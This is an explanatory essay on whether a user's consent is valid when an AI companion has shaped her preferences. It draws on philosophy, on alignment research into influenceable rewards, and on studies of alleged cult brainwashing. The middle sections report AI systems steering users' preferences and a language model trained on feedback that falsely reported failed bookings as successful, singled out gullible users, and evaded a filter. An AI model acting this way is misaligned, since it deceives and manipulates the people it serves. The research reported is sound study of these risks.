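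If she learns the truth and keeps the access in place, a regulator who removed it would be overruling her about her own money and messages. If she has not yet learned the truth, Enoch's theory weakens one objection to stepping in, but the regulator would still need a reason to do so, such as a risk that she will lose her savings. The company, however, needs her permission to read the messages at all, so a defect in her consent may be reason enough for it to stop.

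## Choosing between earlier and later preferences to judge an agreement

After six months, Ana gladly consents to something she would have refused on the first day. If the company has been honest with her throughout, Enoch's theory gives no reason to doubt her consent. But one may still ask why her current preferences should count rather than her earlier ones. Her consent could be judged by her earlier preferences, her later ones, agreement between the two, a weighted sum of them, or her meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. Philosophers have mostly discussed these standards as accounts of prudence, or choosing well for one's own sake. Consent raises a further problem because it also determines what someone else may do.

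### Decisions that change the person deciding

Standard decision theory tells people to choose whatever best satisfies their desires, given what they believe. In her mid-1980s paper *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that this advice falls short for some very big decisions, such as Edward VIII giving up his throne for the woman he loved. Such a decision is irrevocable and likely to change a person's beliefs and desires so much that she will afterwards judge her choices on a different basis. She cannot know that basis beforehand, so even the most careful person has to decide from "within the prison" of her present outlook.

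The philosopher L. A. Paul later brought these problems to wide attention under the name "transformative experience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which teaches people something new and also changes which people and activities they prefer. According to a 2021 Oxford University Press blog post, Paul argues that, on some common assumptions, people may have no satisfactory reasons for making a transformative choice.

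Ana decided each evening whether to talk to the chatbot, but she never decided whether to become someone who wants to share her life with it. Ullmann-Margalit calls this drifting, which means making a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. She cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can commit to a career or a marriage step by step without ever definitely deciding on it.

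Small steps can also be a sensible precaution. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that a couple might live together before marrying, or that an academic might teach abroad for a term before emigrating. Such trials work well when they give people information, but less well when they also change what people want, because people then judge the trial partly by preferences it produced. A free month with a companion chatbot would show Ana what its company is like, but she would also grow attached to it during that month.

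### Why the first day might count

The best argument for using Ana's earlier preferences is that the company had not yet influenced them. If the company could rely only on permission she would have given on the first day, it would gain nothing by spending six months changing her mind.

Cases of temptation also support the earlier self. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines that at 1 p.m. he wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once he logs on, he will want to stay for thirty, and by 1:31 he will wish he had stayed for five. We tend to side with his 1 p.m. self because the preference for thirty minutes lasts only while he is online, and he disowns it as soon as he logs off. If Ana's wish to share her accounts disappeared whenever she spent a week without the chatbot, we could side with her first-day self for the same reason.

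Other changes in preference last. In another of Pettigrew's examples, he values his close friends and his work at an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and would rather keep that life than become a parent. But he knows that if he adopted a child, he would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. Few people would consider this love a lapse like the extra twenty-five minutes online.

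Some decision theorists recommend choosing the plan that looks best now and sticking to it even if one's preferences change. Pettigrew objects that this seems to make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them. Consent would face a similar problem if an agreement were invalid whenever the person's earlier self would have refused it. A student could not validly agree to buy an opera ticket if she would have refused before a music course taught her to love opera. A woman who had been too frightened to let anyone into her flat could not validly invite a neighbour in after successful therapy. A man who would never have lent money to a stranger could not validly lend it to him after they had been friends for ten years.

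One could limit the veto to changes caused by the party who later asks for permission. The student's ticket purchase would then stand if the seller was not her teacher, but the veto would still cancel the loan, because the friend asking for the money is the one who made the lender fond of him. To allow the loan, we would have to explain what makes some influences acceptable and others not, and the veto was attractive because it seemed to make that explanation unnecessary.

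### Being glad afterwards

The later Ana is the one who will answer the request and live with the consequences. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, supports giving priority to people in her position. He considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and will prefer being married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that what she prudentially ought to do depends on how she would feel about each life while leading it, and that her feelings about a life she never leads are irrelevant. Parfit likewise thought that reasons a person will have in the future can already have authority over her now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees that they sometimes do.

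This standard works well for education and friendship, but it gives persuaders too much freedom. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it influences would approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew, developing a point from work by Paul and Sunstein, imagines that he is firmly opposed to adopting a child until his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child, and when the government reveals its methods, he is glad it used them. The methods meet the standard, though they seem incompatible with his autonomy.

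In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) explains why later approval can mislead. She decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knows she will be glad of it tomorrow, which seems to be good reasoning. A fourteen-year-old girl could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby now, since she would love the child and be glad she had it, but Harman thinks the girl should clearly wait.

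Harman thinks the young mother's gladness would be reasonable. The mother might admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still not wish her child away. The mistake lies in a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires, which holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to be in a worse position to judge, you should have that preference now.

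A similar principle is more plausible for beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so a well-informed future self is a kind of expert one can trust in advance. But Harman argues that which preferences are reasonable depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes over time. The girl has no child yet, so love for the child cannot justify conceiving it.

Harman thinks that if someone will be glad they made a choice, that is usually evidence that the choice is good. The gladness is not evidence if it would be unreasonable or based on misleading information. It is also not evidence if it would come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person they would otherwise have become.

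The strength of the girl's gladness doesn't settle what she should choose either. She would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later, and Harman argues that the option that would make someone more glad is not always the one to choose. In Harman's example, Mary is just managing to look after four children and pursue a career. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love the child so much that she could not bear the thought of its not existing. If she decided against a fifth child, she would be glad of that too, but less intensely, because people feel less strongly about a prudent choice than about a child they love.

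Ana's gladness comes from attachment, so the company can't use it as evidence that giving the system access was a good idea. But Harman's argument is about what people should choose beforehand, and it doesn't show that they lack authority over their lives once their attachments have formed. The young mother can consent to medical treatment for the child she now loves, even though she should have waited to have a child. Similarly, Ana's later preference may be a reason to respect what she decides now, even if it was a poor reason for the company to cultivate that preference.

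### "You'll be glad I did it"

Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) applies Harman's question to decisions people make for someone else. Howard retells the story of an old clown from the Fratellini family who said on French television that his father had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. The father would not have been justified in breaking his son's legs even if he had correctly predicted this gratitude.

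The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended parents' authority as a wager that their children will one day see its wisdom, which he called future-oriented consent. John Rawls thought that later approval was not enough. His example was a psychiatrist who gives a patient a treatment that replaces one of her philosophical beliefs. Howard points out that if the treatment alone causes the patient's approval, the psychiatrist argues in a circle when he uses that approval to justify the treatment.

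But Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. Every value has some cause, and a child who had to take piano lessons may later have good reasons of her own for loving music. Howard proposes comparing the attitudes that would follow from each option. If the child would reasonably be glad of the lessons and reasonably regret not having had them, that helps justify making her take them. The clown's father should have noticed that his son would also have been glad to keep his legs intact. He should also have distrusted his son's gratitude for the injury, because the son had fewer options after it and might have talked himself into accepting it.

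The comparison does not always settle which choice to make. Harman uses the example of a deaf baby whose parents must decide whether to choose a cochlear implant, a device that helps profoundly deaf people perceive sound. She assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, and concludes that the parents should choose the implant. Howard rejects that assumption and thinks the child could reasonably be glad of either decision, so the parents have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

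The comparison seems equally inconclusive for Ana. If the chatbot befriends her, she will be glad of its companionship and of the access she gave it. If it doesn't, she will probably be glad that her messages and money are private. The company is also in a weaker position than a parent. Howard focuses on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide. Nobody gave the company authority to form Ana's values, and it could have asked her on the first day.

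### Requiring both selves to agree

A cautious rule would accept Ana's permission only if both her earlier and her later preferences support it. Neither her earlier nor her later self could then complain that the other had given away her privacy. The rule also protects someone who was willing at first but has since changed her mind, which giving a veto only to the earlier self would not do.

For any new permission, though, the rule is as strict as the veto. If the earlier Ana would have refused, there is no permission, and the student still cannot buy her opera ticket. Pettigrew notes a similar difficulty with the advice to choose whichever plan will look best at all times, since no such plan exists when preferences really conflict.

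The rule is more useful for deciding what the company should ask for. Ana might originally have let the system read her calendar, and she would now let it read almost anything. If the company asks only for the calendar, it doesn't need to decide whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

### Adding the two selves together

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires. Pettigrew develops a related idea in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He treats a person as a group of selves who hold different values at different times, and argues that the self making a decision should use a weighted average of the values they all assign to each outcome.

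Suppose Ana values granting access at 2 and refusing it at 6 before the change. Afterwards, she values granting it at 9 and refusing it at 4. Let *w*, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight on Ana's earlier preferences, and 1 − *w* the weight on her later ones.

- Granting access scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which is 9 − 7*w*.
- Refusing scores 6*w* + 4(1 − *w*), which is 4 + 2*w*.

Granting wins when *w* is below 5/9. With equal weights it wins by 5.5 to 5.

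This counts both Ana's earlier and later preferences, but the company can influence the later ones. If it can raise to *V* the value Ana later places on granting access, granting access scores higher whenever *V* is greater than 4/(1 − *w*).

| Weight on the earlier Ana | Granting wins if its later value exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 400 |

If there is no limit to how much Ana can come to want something, the company can overcome any weight below 1, and a weight of 1 brings back the veto. Because the standard depends on how strongly she feels, it also rewards the company for making her feel more strongly. The example of Mary's fifth child shows why that is a mistake even without manipulation.

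A limit on intensity would help. If all values had to lie between 0 and 10, the company could at most raise granting to 10 and lower refusing to 0. A weight of 5/7 or more on the earlier Ana would then protect her refusal. A strong later desire could still outweigh a milder objection, so this version is less rigid than the veto. But someone has to choose the weight and the limit, and feelings have no natural maximum on which to base the limit.

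The weights are difficult to set. Pettigrew asks whether the self who is deciding should count for more than the others, and whether past selves should count at all. In his book he favours giving more weight to selves whose outlook resembles the current one. This is reasonable advice for someone thinking about adoption, but in Ana's case it would favour refusal on the first day and access six months later, because by then the company has changed the self who sets the weights.

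The sums also work only if a 6 means the same to both Anas. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a stable standard of well-being is hard to find when it depends on unstable preferences, and that some natural assumptions threaten to contradict each other. Strength of feeling is also an odd basis for permission, since a patient who only slightly prefers surgery to medication gives the surgeon as much permission as one who strongly prefers it. A weighted average may be a good guide to what to choose, but it does not explain why a slight preference is normally enough for consent.

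### Preferences about how one may change

Since the two Anas disagree, one might ask which of them Ana would prefer to be. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of her paper, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. He then seemed to approve of having a boring man's preferences, which he had not wanted to have beforehand. Ullmann-Margalit asks who should judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

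Pettigrew's main objection to relying on the man's meta-preferences is that they changed along with his preferences. Pettigrew adds that it isn't obvious why meta-preferences should take priority even when they stay the same. If a person wants something and wishes she didn't, she could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

Preferences about how a desire forms may be more useful than preferences about which desire results. Ana might not mind growing fond of new friends, yet object to anyone making her fond of him to get her money. Judging agreements by such preferences would let her keep most of what she gains from education, therapy and friendship, and would single out the kind of influence that worries people about the company. It would also let her decide which influences are good and which are bad.

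Such a preference can also be influenced, and Ana may never have thought about the matter before she started using the system. The natural time to ask her is before the first conversation, because if the company asks later, it can't be sure that its own actions didn't affect her answer.

### Agreeing in advance to be changed

Suppose that on the first day the company asks Ana whether it may try to make her attached to the system. If she says yes, her later desire has a better history because, like the smoker who hires a hypnotist, she chose to let someone else influence what she wants. But she has agreed only to the attempt, so the company still has to ask for permission to read her messages.

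For her advance consent to be informed, Ana would need to know more than "You may enjoy using this product." The company could easily tell her that it profits from attachment, what methods the system uses, and that it intends to ask for access to her accounts later. It could also tell her how often users grant that access and how many later regret it.

It is less clear whether Ana can know what having the new desires will be like. If Ullmann-Margalit and Paul are right, she can't fully know until she has them. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about the value of the experience, even if she can't imagine it. Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they may just be reporting that they are glad their own children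 exist. The testimony of devoted chatbot users has the same weakness. Ana should also ask people who have stopped using the system, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, such as how much money users lost.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), discussing personal data in *Can AI be Consentful?*, write that consent is traditionally assumed to be specific, reversible, and foreseeable in its consequences. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing that data's influence is very hard. Attachment raises a similar problem. Ana can forbid the company to influence her any further, and it must then stop, just as a doctor must stop treatment when the patient asks. But this doesn't restore the preferences she had on the first day. She may not want them back, so the company can't treat her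 failure to withdraw as fresh evidence that she agrees.

Ana could also use the first day to refuse access in advance. Suppose her first choice is to have the chatbot's company without giving it access, her second is to have neither, and her last is to have both. If she foresees that she will give in, her safest choice is never to start. Pettigrew describes a better solution for social media, which is to install an app that logs him off after five minutes. Ana could ask her bank to block the chatbot's access, and then enjoy its company without worrying about what she might later agree to.

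A permanent block would let one of Ana's selves control the rest of her life. Pettigrew raises this as a problem for theories of autonomy, because taking away an option seems to make the later self less autonomous even if it helps the person as a whole run her life as she planned. A block that Ana could lift after a month without the chatbot would be easier to defend. She would still make the final decision, and the company would have to wait for it. But the delay would be bad for her if she had good reason to change her mind, for instance if she had fallen ill and needed the system to pay her bills.

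## Formal models of AI systems that change the preferences they serve

Engineers also have to decide whether Ana's earlier or later preferences should count. Many AI systems learn by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward, which often stands for how satisfied or engaged people are. Computer scientists have modelled what happens when people's preferences change while they use such a system. In these models, some natural ways of setting the reward encourage the system to change those preferences.

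### Why it pays to make people easier to satisfy

Suppose a chatbot's reward is the sum of Ana's daily satisfaction ratings, which are normally 6. The system could spend thirty days steering their conversations in ways that make her depend on it. She would rate those days 2, but afterwards she would rate every day 9. The thirty days lower the total by 120 points and each later day adds 3, so steering her gives the higher total over any period longer than 70 days. The system can find this strategy without being told to change Ana, as long as it tries enough ways of behaving to find the one that scores best.

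An early study of this incentive is Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A system that predicts what users will click can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Designers can hide the second option by letting the system learn only from the immediate result of each recommendation, but Krueger and colleagues found that a seemingly harmless change in training can reveal it again. In their simple tests, a learner could make its later task easier by doing its current one badly. Basic learning algorithms did not do this. When the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, some learners did, because the replacements favoured any learner that had made its own later task easier. In a simulated news feed,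 the same training method produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

By 2022, developers were designing more recommender systems to maximise engagement over long periods. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated such a system and its users, and found that it drove the users' preferences towards a single point on a scale. A system that considered only the next click did the same, but less strongly. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

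### A reward function that changes with the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models people whose preferences change. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. This model has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step.

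Their version adds a set of cognitive states, each written θ. A cognitive state includes everything about a person that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be valued differently in different cognitive states. The function *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives the value that a person in state θ places on the system taking action *a* and the world moving from *s* to *s′*.

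In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural outlook if the system stops. With his natural outlook, Bob values inaction at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values inaction at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. Over three rounds, doing nothing earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the next two, for a total of 100. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction, judging each round by the preferences he has at the time, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

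Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the system should maximise. If Bob starts with his natural outlook and there are three rounds, they give these results:

| Standard | How it evaluates the system's actions | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By Bob's outlook at each moment | Shows conspiracy theories |
| Final reward | By his outlook at the end | Shows conspiracy theories |
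| Initial reward | By his outlook at the start | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | By the outlook he would have had without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | By his outlook at each moment, but the system may not alter how his outlook develops | Nothing |
| Myopic | By his current outlook, counting only the next step | Nothing |
| Privileged | By one outlook that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
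| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that every outlook he could have rates at least as highly as inaction | Nothing |

Most of the standards protect Bob here but fail in other cases. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers first measure his preferences, then under the initial-reward standard the system should keep him one. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Under both the initial-reward and natural-shifts standards, the system should push him into poetry. The constrained and ParetoUD standards leave Derek alone, but often by forbidding the system to do anything at all. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

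Another example is Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is up and energised, she wants it to nudge her in future. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also leaves Diana on the couch. Many people would want a rule that helps Diana and protects Bob, though some would say the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone.

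A model like this can show that an objective rewards a system for changing someone, or that no plan is best by all of her outlooks, but not whether her consent is valid. If Ana values giving the chatbot access at 9, the model records a high reward but not whether she agreed. Engineers could add her agreement to the state of the world, but they would still need a rule for when it counts, and philosophers disagree about what that rule should be.

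### Remedies and their weak points

One remedy is to make the system count rewards over a shorter period. Steering Ana increased the chatbot's total reward only after more than 70 days, so the chatbot would have no reason to start if it counted only 60. For simple cases with two outlooks and a permanent change, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximising real-time reward over a long enough period will bring about the change if the change allows a sufficiently higher average reward. But a shorter period does not remove the incentive for harmful influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that counts only immediate rewards chooses it, while one that also counts later rewards may not.

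In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising departures from natural preference change. The penalty is the difference between how much a user values what she chose and how much she would have valued it if her preferences had developed naturally. If Ana values giving access at 9 and would have valued it at 2 without the chatbot, the penalty is 7. In the simulation, the system with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still engaged users. By the researchers' own measure, the short-sighted system did 40% worse than the system with the penalty, and the far-sighted system did a further 35% worse.

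The method's weak point is its definition of "natural". It approximates life without a recommender by showing users random items, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a chatbot. The penalty also applies to welcome changes. A chatbot would incur it for teaching Ana to love opera, just as it would for teaching her to hand over her bank details.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the system no credit for effects that pass through the user's preferences. When the system evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. The chatbot would get credit for a useful answer, but not for any extra satisfaction that came from making Ana fonder of it, so it would have no incentive to make her fonder of it.

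A warm reply that earns the system credit for pleasing her tonight may still make her more attached to it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their systems can affect preferences as a side effect. Their method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest this may be roughly true of political beliefs, because people are influenced from many directions and can think for themselves. The assumption is less plausible for someone who confides in one chatbot every evening. The method also depends on a good model of how people change, because experiments alone cannot measure the effects it needs to separate when more than one step is involved.

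Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that none of these remedies accounts for whether the user welcomes the change. They argue that a system can separate welcome changes from manipulative ones only by learning her meta-preferences. This is hard for commercial recommenders. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that platforms have largely stopped using people's stated ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. Clicks show what a user chose but not whether she wanted to become someone who would choose it. Asking her would help, ideally before she starts using the system.

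Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, considers a change in someone's values illegitimate if the process harms the person's ability to determine for themselves how their values develop. A chatbot that won Ana's affection by cutting her off from her friends would fail this test, but one that introduced her to opera and left her free to dislike it would pass. Ammann also warns against AI systems that prevent legitimate change, for example by holding people to their initial preferences. Her test distinguishes cases that can't be told apart by the numbers, but engineers have no agreed way to measure self-determination, so they cannot yet simply add it to a reward function.

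### Language models trained on users' approval

These models show that an incentive exists, but not whether real training methods would produce systems that act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. For example, the model learned to tell users that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed.

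In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only some of these users would reward the model for encouraging them. Even when these susceptible users made up just 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from clues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The result held even when the researchers did not tell the model that these users were gullible.

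The researchers tried two ways to prevent this. Replacing up to 75% of the training data with examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

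This is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to find and exploit susceptible people, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model to cultivate desires, because the users in the therapy setting already wanted to do the harmful thing. Another setting is closer to Ana's case. Its users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. But the researchers had designed these users to enjoy the harmful act and give better ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became too unstable to produce more harm.

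A milder version of the problem has since appeared with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that training on users' approval can distort a widely used model's behavior, but not that the model targeted vulnerable users or changed anyone's long-term preferences.

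### Constructive alignment

The most ambitious recent proposal is Kanwal and Tran (2026), *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper that treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and tries to govern it. It assumes that preferences have several layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that they change over time and form partly through interaction. Its model tracks the person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how the system frames a request. The system should then maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

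- **Inner coherence:** conflict between the layers of her preferences stays below a set level.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she does not much regret the course of events when she judges it by her final preferences.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences do not move too far or too fast from where they would be under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system does not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences.
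- **Empowerment:** when the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

Separating beliefs from preferences is an improvement. The limit on factual error would forbid the chatbot from falsely telling Ana that it has no other users, even if she later became glad of the resulting attachment. Reflective endorsement is weaker because, like the "glad afterwards" standard, it relies on preferences that the system may have shaped.

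The formula for bounded influence, which is meant to make up for this, doesn't do everything the paper claims. Kanwal and Tran describe one part as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits how far the person's preferences can be from the baseline at any one time. With a limit of 3 points, the chatbot could shift Ana's preferences by 3 points overnight but not by 4 points over ten years. Another part adds up the distance at every step, so a small but lasting change, such as a love of opera, would count against the system again every day and keep using up the allowance.

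Much also depends on the baseline, which the paper does not fix, though it suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor. Designers could permit much more attachment to a companion chatbot if they compared it with a close human friend than if they compared it with having no companion. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. They present the framework as a starting point, report no experiments, and set none of the numerical limits.

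They call their five limits meta-preferences, but designers choose them on Ana's behalf, and she has not expressed them herself. Ashton and Franklin wanted systems to find out which changes each user would welcome. But a chatbot could satisfy all five limits without anyone asking Ana whether it may try to change what she wants.

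## Studies of conversion and commitment in religious movements accused of brainwashing

In the 1970s, some people in North America and Western Europe gave up college or a career to sell flowers for the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon had founded in 1954. They said they had freely chosen this life, but many of their parents thought the Church had brainwashed them and that their agreement was therefore meaningless. Researchers could partly test the parents' claim by counting how many people visited the Church, how many joined and how many stayed.

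### From Chinese prisons to groups people could leave

The journalist Edward Hunter, who also worked for the CIA, popularised the word "brainwashing" in the 1950s. According to Jensen (1990) in *United States v. Fishman*, Hunter wanted to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs, and he concluded that sophisticated techniques had overpowered their judgement.

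The psychiatrist Robert Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein studied people who had undergone what the Chinese communists called thought reform. Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners, mostly former prisoners, and 15 Chinese intellectuals, all of whom had left China for Hong Kong. Schein studied 15 American civilians who had returned home from imprisonment in China. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson points out that both samples were small and unrepresentative, and that Lifton described only 11 of his 40 subjects in detail. Both researchers may also have missed the most complete conversions, since converts had less reason to leave China. Richardson adds that, even in the short term, the techniques generally did little more than make people comply.

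Most of these people had been unable to leave. But Schein thought his model also applied when the forces keeping someone from leaving were social or psychological rather than physical. Jensen describes the result as a scale from physical coercion to fully independent choice. Religious movements fall between the two, as do college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous.

In the 1970s the clinical psychologist Margaret Singer applied the idea of brainwashing to religious groups whose members could leave. She argued that these groups used psychological coercion instead of physical coercion, and that it worked better. Much of her evidence came from discussion groups she ran for former members. In a 1979 article, *Coming Out of the Cults*, she reported that about three quarters of those attending had left their religious groups through conservatorships, court orders that gave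 parents temporary control over their adult children.

Singer's theory reached a public frightened by the mass suicide and murder of more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones at Jonestown, Guyana, in November 1978. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that people became much more sympathetic to talk of brainwashing after the deaths, although Jones's group differed from most new religions in important ways.

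### A thousand guests in London

The sociologist Eileen Barker conducted the best-known field study of the Unification Church. She spent about two years negotiating access and would not start without independent funding and a complete list of British members. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she explains that she used the list to choose members at random for interviews, which usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups. BRIN, an archive of British data on religion, lists samples of 224 members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend a workshop.

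Barker followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were still full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that the Church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible.

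The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern in the United States. He followed 104 guests through a 21-day series of workshops and tested them at several points. According to *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who stayed past the first two days had felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the Church than those who dropped out later in the workshops.

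This suggests that lonely people were more likely to join, but only about nine of Galanter's guests joined, too few to support a firm conclusion. Loneliness also does not show that joining was a mistake, since someone with few friends has more to gain from a close community.

Barker's critics reply that keeping 4% of guests as full-time members after a short workshop is remarkable. They compare it with the preacher Billy Graham's crusades, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went home to their jobs. The comparison is rough because people who agree to a residential workshop are probably more curious than people who spend an evening in a stadium. But the critics are right that a technique can fail with most people and still work very well on a few. For example, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained misled only a few susceptible simulated users, so its average effect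 would have looked small.

The London results may also not apply everywhere. The most serious complaints about deception came from the San Francisco area, where, according to Galanter's later work, the Church generally recruited people without identifying itself.

These studies are strong evidence against the claim that an ordinary person who attended a workshop would be unable to resist. But they cannot show whether the people who joined gave valid consent. A high joining rate would not have shown coercion, because nearly everyone who tastes a good ice cream may want another. A low rate does not rule out wrongdoing either, since a fraud that fools one person in a hundred still wrongs that person. Because the workshops lasted only days or weeks, the rates are also weak evidence about a member who signs over an inheritance after ten years in the group.

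### Which former members to believe

Researchers who favoured the brainwashing theory seldom studied current members. Barker's 1986 review reports that they relied mainly on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Deprogrammers, usually hired by parents, kidnapped members and held them until they renounced the group. Several studies found that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups much more harshly than people who had left on their own.

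Richardson thinks deprogramming explains much of the difference. A deprogrammer told the captive that the group had brainwashed him, and the deprogramming succeeded when he agreed. His later testimony repeated what the deprogrammer had taught him. Deprogrammers also locked their captives in, and in that respect deprogramming was closer than a Unification workshop to what Lifton and Schein had studied.

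The two kinds of leavers may also have differed from the start. Members who left on their own may have been less involved or less badly treated. Parents would have been most likely to pay for a kidnapping when they saw no sign that their child would leave. Asking only voluntary leavers could therefore make the group look better than it was.

The results of surveys of former members depend heavily on the sample. In a survey by Conway, Siegelman and Coggins, 70% of 426 former members had been deprogrammed, and 44% came from the Unification Church. In a later survey of 301 former members by the psychologist Michael Langone, 13% had been deprogrammed and 5% came from that church. They had also spent an average of 6.7 years in their groups, compared with 2.7 years in the earlier survey. Because the first survey drew heavily on young recruits to one church, it is a poor guide to groups that keep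 people for much longer.

Current members are not neutral witnesses either. Richardson cites a finding that Unification Church members felt they got more from their church than comparable young Presbyterians and Catholics felt they got from theirs. Richardson also cites studies that found less distress and drug use among people who joined new religions. These findings give reason to doubt that membership was generally harmful. But, as in Harman's argument about later gladness, a member's satisfaction may come from an attachment that the group created.

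Observers who joined in could see the methods for themselves. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes a three-day workshop in California that Galanti, an anthropologist, attended under an assumed identity. She expected brainwashing and did not find it, but she was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her. Her experience shows that treating brainwashing and free choice as the only two possibilities can be misleading. Barker also rejected both extremes and tried to find out how much the person and the group each contributed to conversion.

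### What the American Psychological Association decided

In the mid-1980s, the American Psychological Association (APA) asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. The APA's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology told the task force in a memorandum headed *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987) that it could not accept the report because it lacked scientific rigour and an "evenhanded critical approach". The board warned the members not to imply that the APA supported their views. It added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

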